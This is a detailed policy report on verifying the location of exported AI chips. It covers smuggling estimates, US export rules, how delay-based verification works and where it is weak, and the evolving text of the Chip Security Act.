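# Location verification for exported AI chips: US legislation, chipmakers' tools, and their use for international agreements

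## How AI chips reach forbidden buyers, and why their location matters

Location verification means checking where a computer chip is after export, whether by inspection, records or signals. Interest in it grew out of US export controls on AI chips, the processors that companies use by the thousand to train and run AI models. The United States has restricted sales of the most capable of these chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them there. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exported chips to come with a way to confirm their location. Researchers who study international agreements on AI have also taken up the technology, because states that agreed to limit AI development would need ways to check each other's compliance, and knowing where each side keeps its chips is a natural first step.

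### What the controls forbid

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers and enforces the controls. They apply to chips above set performance levels and cover export from the United States, re-export from one foreign country to another, and transfer between parties inside a foreign country. Because the controls depend on the buyer's nationality as well as the destination, a company headquartered in China, or with a parent company there, needs a license wherever it takes delivery.

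The rules on which sales are lawful have changed often. BIS tightened them in October 2023. In April 2025 it added a license requirement for the H20, a chip that Nvidia, the leading US designer, had built to fit under the earlier limits; the government lifted that restriction in July. Since December 2025 the government has allowed some sales of a stronger chip, the H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out how the agency would judge license applications for such sales. Under the conditions filed with the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sent to US customers, and the recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use. As a result, chips of the same model can be legal at one site and illegal at another, with no difference in the hardware.

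### From the designer to the end user

A chip usually changes hands several times before anyone switches it on. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that each sale is an opportunity for diversion, which means moving a legally exported chip to a place or user that the rules forbid. He also said that US officers have little chance to intervene when a shipment is diverted, because US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad but factories in other countries make them.

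*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes Nvidia's sales channels. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and others buy from companies such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, which build the chips into complete servers. Many buy from resellers, which are numerous, mostly small, and spread around the world. The resellers get their stock from a few large distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics.

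Companies along this chain are hard to hold legally responsible for diversion. Nvidia or a server builder is liable for a later resale only if it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. BIS guidance requires sellers to ask questions when a transaction looks suspicious, and they cannot protect themselves by avoiding the answers. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, but proving a case against one may require access to its records and a visit to its premises, which are hard to arrange without the foreign government's help.

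Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual pattern of diversion in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company then disappears. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a larger variant. Smugglers set up a working cloud company as a front, order directly from a server builder or chipmaker, and re-export some of the chips. Because the company has a real data center with servers in it, a visitor who doesn't check individual chips may not notice that any are missing.

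In *Covert Compute*, an investigation for the research nonprofit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) found other routes: acquisitions by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* lists 11 tactics smugglers could use between the initial purchase and transshipment, and concludes that evasion is probably more common than people have assumed.

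BIS looks for all this using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and checks on end users abroad. Its budget was $191 million in 2025. CNAS calculated that the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double what the agency spent on export enforcement in a year. The administration has since requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think that would still leave a gap.

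### How many chips

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, and the published totals extrapolate from those.

The CNAS estimate for 2024 comes from a Monte Carlo simulation by Timothy Fist and Erich Grunewald. The simulation repeatedly picks a random value from a plausible range for each uncertain input, such as the number of front companies or the size of their orders, and computes a total. The median total was about 140,000 chips, with a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. As a rough comparison, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. These implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's main data-center chip at the time. CNAS calls the listing data patchy and probably unreliable.

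CSET cites a higher figure. Tavenner writes that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025 according to "one estimate", without naming who made it. The most likely source is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its median for the two years is 466,000 chips, with a 90 percent interval from 211,000 to almost 1.1 million. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives a number even closer to CSET's, 452,000, but it is in H100-equivalents rather than chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines a chip's value in this unit as its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by the H100's, so one chip of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation can count as more than two.

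| Period | Earlier estimates, chips | Epoch AI, chips | Earlier estimates, H100-equivalents | Epoch AI, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | 378,000 | 466,000 | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China. For diversion, it added up the alleged cases of 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, reduced the figure to allow for error and exaggeration, and then scaled it up to account for unknown cases. For resale, it multiplied the number of vendors in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors. The diversion method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the resale method 700,000. The combined estimate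 is about 660,000, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

That agreement is weaker support than it seems. The resale model takes its 2024 vendor counts and most of its sales volumes from CNAS, so the published estimates rely on many of the same newspaper reports. Averaging the two sets of simulated results also narrows the interval without adding evidence.

Confirmed cases set a minimum for the number of smuggled chips but give almost no information about the maximum. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, the share of diversion that anyone detects. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch AI relied partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud to choose a median of 25 percent, and it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. If investigators had confirmed 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent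 and a million at 10 percent.

Adding up the allegations does not give a minimum number of smuggled chips, since some may be false. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 chips, it could not find 50,000 of them. Those 50,000 make up almost a third of the chips on Epoch AI's list. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and that Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI had allowed for this by modeling the number diverted as anything from zero to 50,000. Grunewald also cites newer press allegations about a Megaspeed executive, based on two people who know her, that she helped arrange the movement of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would exceed the total on Epoch AI's list,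 though it is unclear how many of the 240,000 were among Megaspeed's own purchases.

Trade statistics can indicate smuggling even when no one is caught. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not prove it, because two countries' customs records can differ for innocent reasons. CNAS recommended location verification partly to replace such inferences with data. If owners had to show periodically that their chips were not in China, BIS could investigate the chips that went unverified and better estimate how many had been smuggled.

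### Where a chip is, who uses it and what it computes

A chip's owner can break the rules even if the chip is where it should be. Avellar and Grunewald sort the available checks by what each can establish. End-location checks test whether a chip is still in its authorized place. They include site visits and delay-based location verification, which times a chip's replies to servers at known places to calculate the farthest away it could be. End-user checks look at who is buying the chips or gaining access to them, for instance by tracing a customer's owners through corporate filings. End-use checks look at what the computing is for. The methods for this are more limited: comparing a customer's declared purpose with its known line of business, or auditing how much capacity a cloud company has assigned to each customer.

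A rented chip can be in one country while its user is in another. Megaspeed installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. The customer sends its data and programs over the internet, chips in Malaysia process them, and the results go back to China. Until November 2026 this was generally legal so long as neither the chips' owner nor the owner's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. A flawless location check would have found every one of those servers in its declared building, even though Chinese companies were using them. Renting is also a significant channel. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power, and Epoch AI's smuggling totals don't include remote use.

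On November 15, 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from getting around the chip controls by computing remotely in third countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect four days later as an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the agency still collects comments. (Following an executive order, it uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules had "AI".) Exporters now need a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will decide applications case by case.

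The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. That is roughly 760 H100s by Nvidia's published specifications. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work across linked sites. The requirement also applies when a data center takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Operators that were already serving them have 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

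Little of this depends on where the chips are. To comply, an exporter or cloud company has to learn who its customers are and who owns them, which a timing signal doesn't reveal. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show each visitor. A Chinese retailer could rent the same servers in the same building to rank products or to train a large AI model, and it would need a license only for the training. Telling the two uses apart requires workload verification, which means checking what computation a chip has performed.

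Location still matters under the new rule. BIS also requires a license for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a higher risk of diversion there, though US-based companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. A license to ship a chip to Malaysia means little if the chip doesn't stay there. A cloud company can cut off access to a rented chip when its license requires it, but BIS can't enforce any conditions on a chip that has been moved into China.

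### Policing exports and verifying an agreement

All the checks described so far help one government enforce its own law. Avellar and Grunewald define this kind of verification as obtaining information that shows, with high confidence, whether someone has violated the controls. The United States writes the rule, approves the method and reads the result. The buyer accepts the check as a condition of sale, and China, which the rule targets, has no part in the arrangement.

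Each party to an agreement between states needs evidence that the others are keeping their commitments, and must open some of its own activity to them in return. The evidence must convince a government that did not build the verification tool and has reason to distrust whoever did, while revealing as little as possible about commercial and military secrets. Export enforcement mostly involves checking whether a chip is outside China, but an agreement between the United States and China would cover chips that are lawfully in both countries, including ones that Chinese companies designed and made. Such an agreement would probably focus on what those chips compute, and location would be used to confirm that each side has declared all of its hardware.

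The two purposes share much of the same equipment. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes that chips able to report their location accurately could support export controls and help governments cooperate to keep advanced hardware from terrorist groups and rogue states. Avellar and Grunewald see export enforcement as a chance to test methods that a later agreement on AI could use. Joint use, in which rival states each rely on a tool's results about the other, requires more of the technology than either proposal has yet had to demonstrate. It is unclear whether enforcing export controls brings verification hardware to maturity faster than research aimed at treaties does and, if so, whether a rival will ever trust a tool that the United States first imposed to deny it chips.

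## Measuring where a chip is by signal delay

Delay-based location verification uses trusted computers, called landmark servers, to time a chip's replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply can only come from nearby.

Computer scientists developed most of the technique for other purposes, chiefly to check that cloud companies kept customers' data in the country named in the contract. The idea of using it for AI chips goes back to early 2024. *AI compute governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, credits the idea to a CNAS report, probably one from that January. The current proposal comes from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in April 2024. They compared ways of locating a chip and concluded that a delay-based version needing only new software was feasible and cheap.

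### A timed challenge

The server must identify which chip answered as well as measure how long the answer took. The manufacturer gives each chip a private key, a secret number that stays inside the device, and keeps a record of the matching public key. The chip can sign a message by using its private key to compute another number, the signature, from the message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but producing it requires the private key. Engineers call this way of proving a device's identity attestation.

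A check runs as follows:

1. The landmark server generates a random number, the challenge, and sends it to the chip, noting the time on its own clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and returns the signature.
3. The server notes when the signature arrives and checks it against the chip's public key.
4. If the signature is valid, the server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

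The challenge has to be new and unpredictable each time. Otherwise the owner could collect the signature in advance and have an ordinary computer near the server send it. With a fresh challenge, the chip cannot produce the signature until the challenge reaches it. An owner could still put a relay beside the server, but the relay would have to forward the challenge to the real chip and wait for the signature, so the delay the server measures would include the trip to the chip and back.

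To turn time into distance, let *T* be the round-trip time, *d* the distance to the chip, *c* the speed of light, and *p* the shortest time in which the chip could possibly compute its signature. The signal covers the distance twice, and each trip takes at least *d*/*c*. So

*T* ≥ 2*d*/*c* + *p*,

and therefore

*d* ≤ *c* × (*T* − *p*) / 2.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time left after subtracting *p* adds 150 km to how far away the chip could be. Light in optical fiber moves at about two-thirds of that speed, so each millisecond adds 100 km.

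The value of *p* has to be a guaranteed minimum, because an average could make the calculated distance limit too short. If designers set *p* to zero, the limit is still correct but looser than necessary. If they set it to 5 milliseconds and an owner finds a way to produce the signature in 3, the server wrongly counts 2 milliseconds of travel as computing, and the chip could be 300 km beyond the limit.

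### Fast and slow replies

Suppose a license allows a chip to be in Singapore, and a landmark server there receives a valid reply from the chip in 2 milliseconds. Even if the whole delay was travel time, the chip is at most 300 km away, or about 200 km if the signal traveled through fiber. The chip therefore cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore.

If the reply takes 30 milliseconds instead, the chip could be up to 4,500 km away, or 3,000 km if the signal travels by fiber. Shenzhen and Singapore are both within that range. The reply doesn't rule out diversion, but it isn't evidence of it either, since a chip in the next building could reply just as slowly over a congested or indirect connection.

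| Reply time | Maximum distance at the speed of light | Maximum distance at fiber speed | Shenzhen ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 300 km | 200 km | Yes |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | Yes |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | Only if the signal used fiber |
| 30 ms | 4,500 km | 3,000 km | No |

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, call round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because whoever controls the machine can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than light. The method can therefore prove that a chip is near a permitted place, but never that it is far from one.

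Ordinary internet traffic is often slow enough to make this a practical problem. IAPS traced a packet that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to a server in New York, about 7,500 km away, because it went through Stockholm and Munich first. It also found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. At 150 km per millisecond, a reply that slow could have come from anywhere on Earth.

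IAPS worked through an example using real network timings. A Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark server is in Osaka, about 400 km away. The one-way signal time of 4.665 milliseconds puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka at fiber speed, which excludes China. North Korea is within range, but IAPS thought its internet connections were far too poor for such a quick reply. In a second version, the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The time rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the limit to 4,848 km. The regulator learns only that it can no longer rule out China, which is a reason to investigate.

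The choice of speed in the formula involves a tradeoff between security and false alarms. Laser and radio links can be faster than fiber, so only the speed of light in a vacuum gives a limit that nobody can beat. But using it widens every circle by half, so the test fails to clear more chips that are in permitted locations. After some experiments with real timings, IAPS guessed that this might happen in more than 50 percent of cases.

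One popular answer to slow replies is to treat a chip as being in a restricted place whenever the measurements can't exclude it, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests regulators could do. This removes any advantage in adding delay, but if that guess is right and half of the honest chips also fail, investigators will spend most of their time on innocent owners. An unsigned design paper based partly on interviews with seven academics, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only when the suspicious readings persist. Waiting helps when the delay comes from temporary congestion, but a chip with a permanently indirect route would need a closer server or some other kind of check, such as a visit.

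### Accuracy, and sites near a border

One nearby server is enough to show that a chip has not been moved to a distant country. To find where a chip is, a regulator needs several servers. The signal delay from each server sets a maximum distance to the chip, which defines a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

Published accuracy figures vary a lot. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) gives a median error of about 60 miles (100 km). The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites two studies with errors under 100 km, one using 80 landmark servers in Europe and the other using 450 in the United States. IAPS mentions an algorithm with a median error below 10 km where servers are plentiful and well placed.

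These figures describe best guesses at a chip's position, not limits on where it could be. To make such guesses, landmark servers first time messages to each other and fit a curve that relates delay to distance on real networks. The unsigned design would use a curve that covers about 95 percent of those measurements, so roughly one pair in 20 would be farther apart than the curve allows. The formula above has no such exceptions when used with the speed of light in a vacuum, but its circles are larger.

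Alpay and Alpay tested the method on rented chips, using RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices at registered positions. For a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 169 devices replied. The researchers discarded one reply because its time was physically impossible, evidently because the device's registered position was wrong. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of the data center named by the provider and excluded all 11 decoy cities. The fastest round trip took 0.79 milliseconds, which means the machine was at most 79 km from that device at fiber speed, or 118 km at the speed of light in a vacuum. For an older V100 with no measuring device so close, the result was 270 km. An earlier test on a machine in Sofia used only 30 devices, gave a limit of 3,168 km and did not exclude Reykjavik.

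The experiment ran over the public internet without special equipment, which is encouraging. But the timed packets were ordinary network replies from the host computer, and a separate program identified the chip. The experiment therefore located the machine's internet connection and relied on the chip being in that machine.

An error of 60 miles matters much more near a restricted country than in Singapore. IAPS uses the example of Gdansk in Poland and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, which are about 100 km apart. A reply to a landmark server in Gdansk would have to arrive within about 0.67 milliseconds to rule out Kaliningrad, or within 1 millisecond if the signal is assumed to travel at fiber speed. A server in Warsaw couldn't distinguish between the two cities, because it is about 280 km from both. Taiwan and South Korea raise similar problems, and the unsigned design would place servers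 more densely there.

### Satellite positioning and network records

GPS is far more precise, often to within a few meters, but its signals seldom reach a chip inside a data center, and they are easy to imitate because the civilian version isn't encrypted. Researchers built a GPS spoofer for about $200, according to IAPS, and a University of Texas team used fake signals to steer a yacht off course without its instruments registering anything wrong. A GPS receiver also calculates and reports its own position, so someone hiding a smuggled chip could falsify the report, since they would control the receiver, the antenna and the building around them.

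Newer satellite services are harder to fake. Galileo, the European system, can authenticate its signals, and a commercial service called Satellite Time and Location also offers some protection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests using them where accuracy matters most, such as at data centers close to a border. The owner would have to install an antenna and might need a secure clock near the chip to prevent anyone from replaying genuine signals recorded earlier.

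Network-topology methods estimate a device's position from its internet address, the cell towers in range or the names of nearby wifi networks. They can be accurate to within 50 to 500 meters. But an owner can make a device appear to be in another country by routing its traffic through there, and IAPS cites a demonstration that cost less than $120. The records are still useful as a cross-check. If a chip's replies suggest it is in Malaysia but its packets pass through Guangzhou, an investigator has a reason to look into the mismatch.

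Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists geofencing as a third main approach, alongside GPS and timed pings. Geofencing limits what a chip can do outside a set area, so it needs one of the other methods to locate the chip.

Locating a chip by signal delay is much less precise than using GPS, but IAPS preferred it because it is harder to fake. The messages are encrypted, and the method depends relatively little on public infrastructure.

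### What the chip and the data center need

The main component this method needs, a secret key in the chip, already exists. James Petrie, a specialist in computing security at the Future of Life Institute, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that, according to Nvidia's documents, the key is on the die, the piece of silicon that holds the processor, where it is very hard to remove. Companies already use such keys. Intel offers a service that performs attestation for Nvidia's H100 and B200 (Intel, 2026), which customers use to confirm that they are sending sensitive data to a genuine chip in a secure state. The service doesn't tell them where the chip is.

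Location verification would need firmware, the low-level software built into a device, that accepts a challenge, passes it to the secure part of the chip and returns the signature without exposing the key. IAPS thought the security processors in existing Nvidia and AMD chips could probably do this after an update. The chip doesn't need an accurate clock, because the server does the timing, but it would need one if it had to shut itself down after going too long without a successful check.

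Most AI chips don't manage their own internet connections, so an ordinary processor (CPU) in the same server would exchange messages with the landmark servers for them. The unsigned design requires that the CPU only pass on the AI chip's signatures and never be able to produce them. In that design, the landmark server first authenticates the chip, then times a series of pings, typically 20, and keeps the fastest because congestion can only add delay. If the CPU answers those pings, they measure the distance to the CPU. Finding the AI chip's maximum distance requires a timed reply containing a signature that only that chip could have made. Products that combine both processors in one unit reduce the problem.

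Data centers normally block unexpected messages from outside, so the operator would have to let the location check through the firewall. Some facilities keep their most sensitive machines off the internet, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* lists compatibility with such sites as an open question.

### The H100 prototype

By July 2025 a small team, described by the Foundation for American Innovation as experts in data-center security, had the method working on an H100. They built the prototype in a few weeks from off-the-shelf software and used the chip's confidential-computing features, which keep data encrypted while the chip processes it. According to Transformer, the landmark servers ran on Google Cloud Run, which rents out computing capacity on demand.

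The prototype, which Avellar and Grunewald call a rudimentary version, is good evidence that a standard chip can take part without any change to its hardware. It is much weaker evidence about performance, because neither account names the engineers or reports how accurately they located the chip. The demonstration also can't show how well the method works against an owner who doesn't want the chip found, since the people who ran it did.

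Technology and semiconductor trade associations have argued that the method is untested and needs validation at global scale before any law requires it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, calls that a Catch-22, because companies have little reason to deploy the technology widely until the law requires it. Nvidia has developed its own location verification software that uses reply delays, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

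The associations' case is stronger on adversarial testing. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the verification technology company Lucid Computing, sets out a plan for such tests. A government-funded institute would attack Lucid's equipment without showing the company the test plan in advance, and would publish both failures and successes. The tests would cover, among other things, whether the equipment detects an unauthorized move of AI chips.

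IAPS estimates that deployment would take six months, according to Transformer, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years. The paper rates the method's feasibility as high and its precision as relatively low.

### What it would cost

IAPS estimated in 2024 that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It assumed several dozen landmark servers at most, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Forty such servers would cost between $300,000 and $900,000 over three years, and the higher figure would leave little of the $1 million to pay engineers to write the firmware.

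Avellar and Grunewald put the cost higher, at under $1 million for the firmware alone plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. They credit both figures to the 2024 paper, but its $1 million covered the servers too, and the annual figure doesn't appear in it. The annual range comes from an IAPS estimate, reported in Transformer, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each.

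The later estimate has more servers and a much higher price for each. The larger number makes sense if the aim is to locate chips accurately anywhere in the world, which AI Frontiers says would take fewer than 500 servers. A few dozen might be enough to show that chips have not gone to China or Russia. IAPS would put several on each continent far from those countries and roughly one in each major city or subregion of East Asia and Eastern Europe. Renting capacity from cloud companies could reduce the price, but the unsigned design warns against data centers that route traffic through private backbone networks, which can add delay.

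Even $12.5 million a year is less than 7 percent of BIS's 2025 budget, and Avellar and Grunewald propose that the chipmakers set up the servers. None of these figures includes the cost of following up on chips whose signal delays don't confirm they are in a permitted location. If slow connections are as common as IAPS feared, follow-up could easily be the largest expense.

### Keys, servers and silent chips

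The formula assumes that only one chip can produce the signature. If an owner extracted the key and copied it to another device, that device could stay in Malaysia and answer every challenge while the real chip worked in China. Giving every chip its own key limits the damage, because a stolen key then compromises one chip rather than a whole product line. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its confidential-computing system to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, which a smuggler would have. Extracting a key requires specialized laboratory equipment, so it is probably a greater worry with governments than with resellers.

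Tee and Happel instead propose identifying chips by their physical differences, since no two leave the factory exactly alike. In their test, many parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed forms a fingerprint. The server sends a number that changes the conditions of the race, so each challenge produces a different fingerprint and an old answer can't be reused. The manufacturer would record a set of fingerprints for each chip before selling it. On 24 rented H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and taking the better of two runs raised that to 100 percent.

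Twenty-four chips is a very small sample for a system that would have to tell millions apart, and the researchers have not yet shown that fingerprints survive shipping, aging and changes in temperature. Timing is a harder problem because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. An owner who found a way to run the test 1 percent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough time for a signal to travel 4,350 km and back at the speed of light. A chip in Shenzhen could then pass as one in Singapore. Leaving the fingerprint out of the timed exchange would avoid this, but then a distant chip could supply the fingerprint while a nearby device answered the timed challenge. For now, fingerprints look more useful as an extra check on identity than as a replacement for keys.

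A regulator also has to trust the landmark servers, because someone who took control of one could make it report false times. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who manipulated a third of the servers shifted a device's apparent position by about 700 km. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng et al., 2024) partly remedies this by combining measurements in a way that still works when a large fraction of the participants are dishonest. But it needs several servers within useful range of each chip, and the cheapest plans have only one per city. Regulators can also harden the servers and lock them in secure cages. Servers inside China would improve accuracy there, but Chinese agencies could more easily get access to them.

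The effect of changing a signal's route depends on how the regulator calculates location. A private line can be faster than the public internet, so it can mislead a system that converts delay to distance using a curve based on ordinary traffic, though it can't exceed the limit set by the speed of light. Extra delay only enlarges the circle in a system that tests for nearness, but it can shift the estimated position in a system that calculates one. One study that IAPS cites moved a device's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. Placing servers close to where the chips should be helps against both faster lines and added delay. A central registry of each chip's owner and expected location also helps, since a false position would have to match the registered one.

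A chip that is switched off can't respond, so the method can't track chips through shipping and storage, when many diversions happen. It can reveal afterward that a chip never began responding from its declared site, provided that somebody has a record of which chips should be responding. The unsigned design would also require owners to report resales and retirements, so that legitimate reasons for a chip not responding are on record.

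How much these weaknesses matter depends on who is trying to cheat. IAPS uses a three-level classification from CNAS. A minimally adversarial owner, such as a US technology company, spends little on cheating and is very afraid of being caught. A covertly adversarial owner, such as an international shell company, will spend more but still wants to stay hidden. An openly adversarial owner, such as a hostile state, spends heavily and doesn't mind being discovered. IAPS expects delay-based checks to deter the first group and probably the second, which would have to keep thousands of false positions consistent all the time. It expects the checks only to raise the third group's costs and occasionally catch it. IAPS compares the method to a spam filter, which is useful even though determined senders get through.

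Export enforcement mostly involves the first two groups. IAPS places treaty verification in the third, which it says would require "provably secure" hardware or software. None of the experiments so far comes near that standard. Rival states would also have to agree on who holds the keys and runs the servers. Under the current proposals, American companies would install the keys in the chips and run the servers that time the chips' responses.

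## The Chip Security Act, from the 2025 bill to the 2026 defense bill

The Chip Security Act would order the US Commerce Department to require some way to detect the diversion of exported AI chips. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House as H.R. 3447 on May 15, 2025, with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, as co-lead. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsors the companion bill, S. 1705. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, endorses the Act and lists six other original cosponsors in the House, three from each party.

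As of December 5, 2026, Congress has not passed the Chip Security Act, but congressional leaders have reportedly agreed to put it into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. The U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required location verification in every exported AI chip within 180 days of becoming law. The 2026 versions give the Commerce Department a year and let it accept other checks, including periodic audits. Some papers published in 2026 still quote the 2025 wording.

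In July 2025, two months after the bill appeared, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that Commerce and other agencies explore using location verification features to make sure that advanced chips are not in countries of concern. Huizenga says his bill directly supports that recommendation, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. But exploring the technology is a much smaller commitment than requiring it by a fixed date.

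### Four versions of the main requirement

The sponsors circulated a rewrite of the bill, the U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July 15, 2025. An ANS, or amendment in the nature of a substitute, replaces a bill's whole text. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later revision by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026. Huizenga then offered a version dated June 28, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the House defense bill. The final defense bill could differ from this version.

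| Provision | Bill, May 2025 | Draft, July 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | NDAA amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
| What would satisfy it | Location verification in every exported chip | A choice of mechanisms, including audits | A choice of mechanisms, including audits | A choice of mechanisms, including audits |
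| Rule on reporting suspected diversion or tampering | Required | Required | Required | Optional |
| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce finds suitable ones | Commerce "shall" require them | "Shall" | "May" | "May" |

The original bill required every covered chip to be "outfitted with" mechanisms that carry out location verification. The July draft replaced "outfitted with" by "secured by". An audit can secure a chip without anyone adding anything to it, so the new wording made room for checks that involve no technology at all. The draft also gave examples of what would count as a chip security mechanism, the Act's general term for the checks it accepts. The June 2026 text keeps these examples with small changes:

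- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the buyer's approved destination;
- periodic statements from a company confirming that all of its chips are accounted for;
- delay-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, which the bill calls "ping-based";
- any other mechanism, or combination of them, that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

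The bill uses "attestations" for the company statements, which are unrelated to the cryptographic proofs that a chip makes with its secret key. A US company that signs one must also certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Under the July draft, only US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries could make these statements. The 2026 amendment also allows them from any other organization that Commerce considers reliable.

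Commerce would choose among these mechanisms and could vary its choice by region and company. It might accept statements from a large American cloud company that runs its own data centers in Japan but require delay checks from a new reseller in Malaysia. That would fit the known pattern of diversion. Because Commerce could choose other mechanisms, the Act could also take effect without any landmark servers in operation.

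The verification requirement also changed. The 2025 bill required the mechanism to verify a chip's location, while the 2026 versions require it to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. The June text defines such a destination as a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia, or any other country that Commerce names. If someone moved a chip from Malaysia to Thailand in violation of its license, the mechanism would not have to detect the move.

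This narrower standard suits delay-based location verification, because one quick reply can be enough to show that a chip is not in China. Commerce would need the dense network of servers that precise positioning requires only near the borders of embargoed countries.

Two qualifications limit how much Commerce must do. The mechanisms must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, wording that comes from the 2025 bill. The March version also required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June amendment changed this to the extent consistent with recommendations that Commerce itself would send to Congress, so a reluctant department could keep the requirements weak by recommending little.

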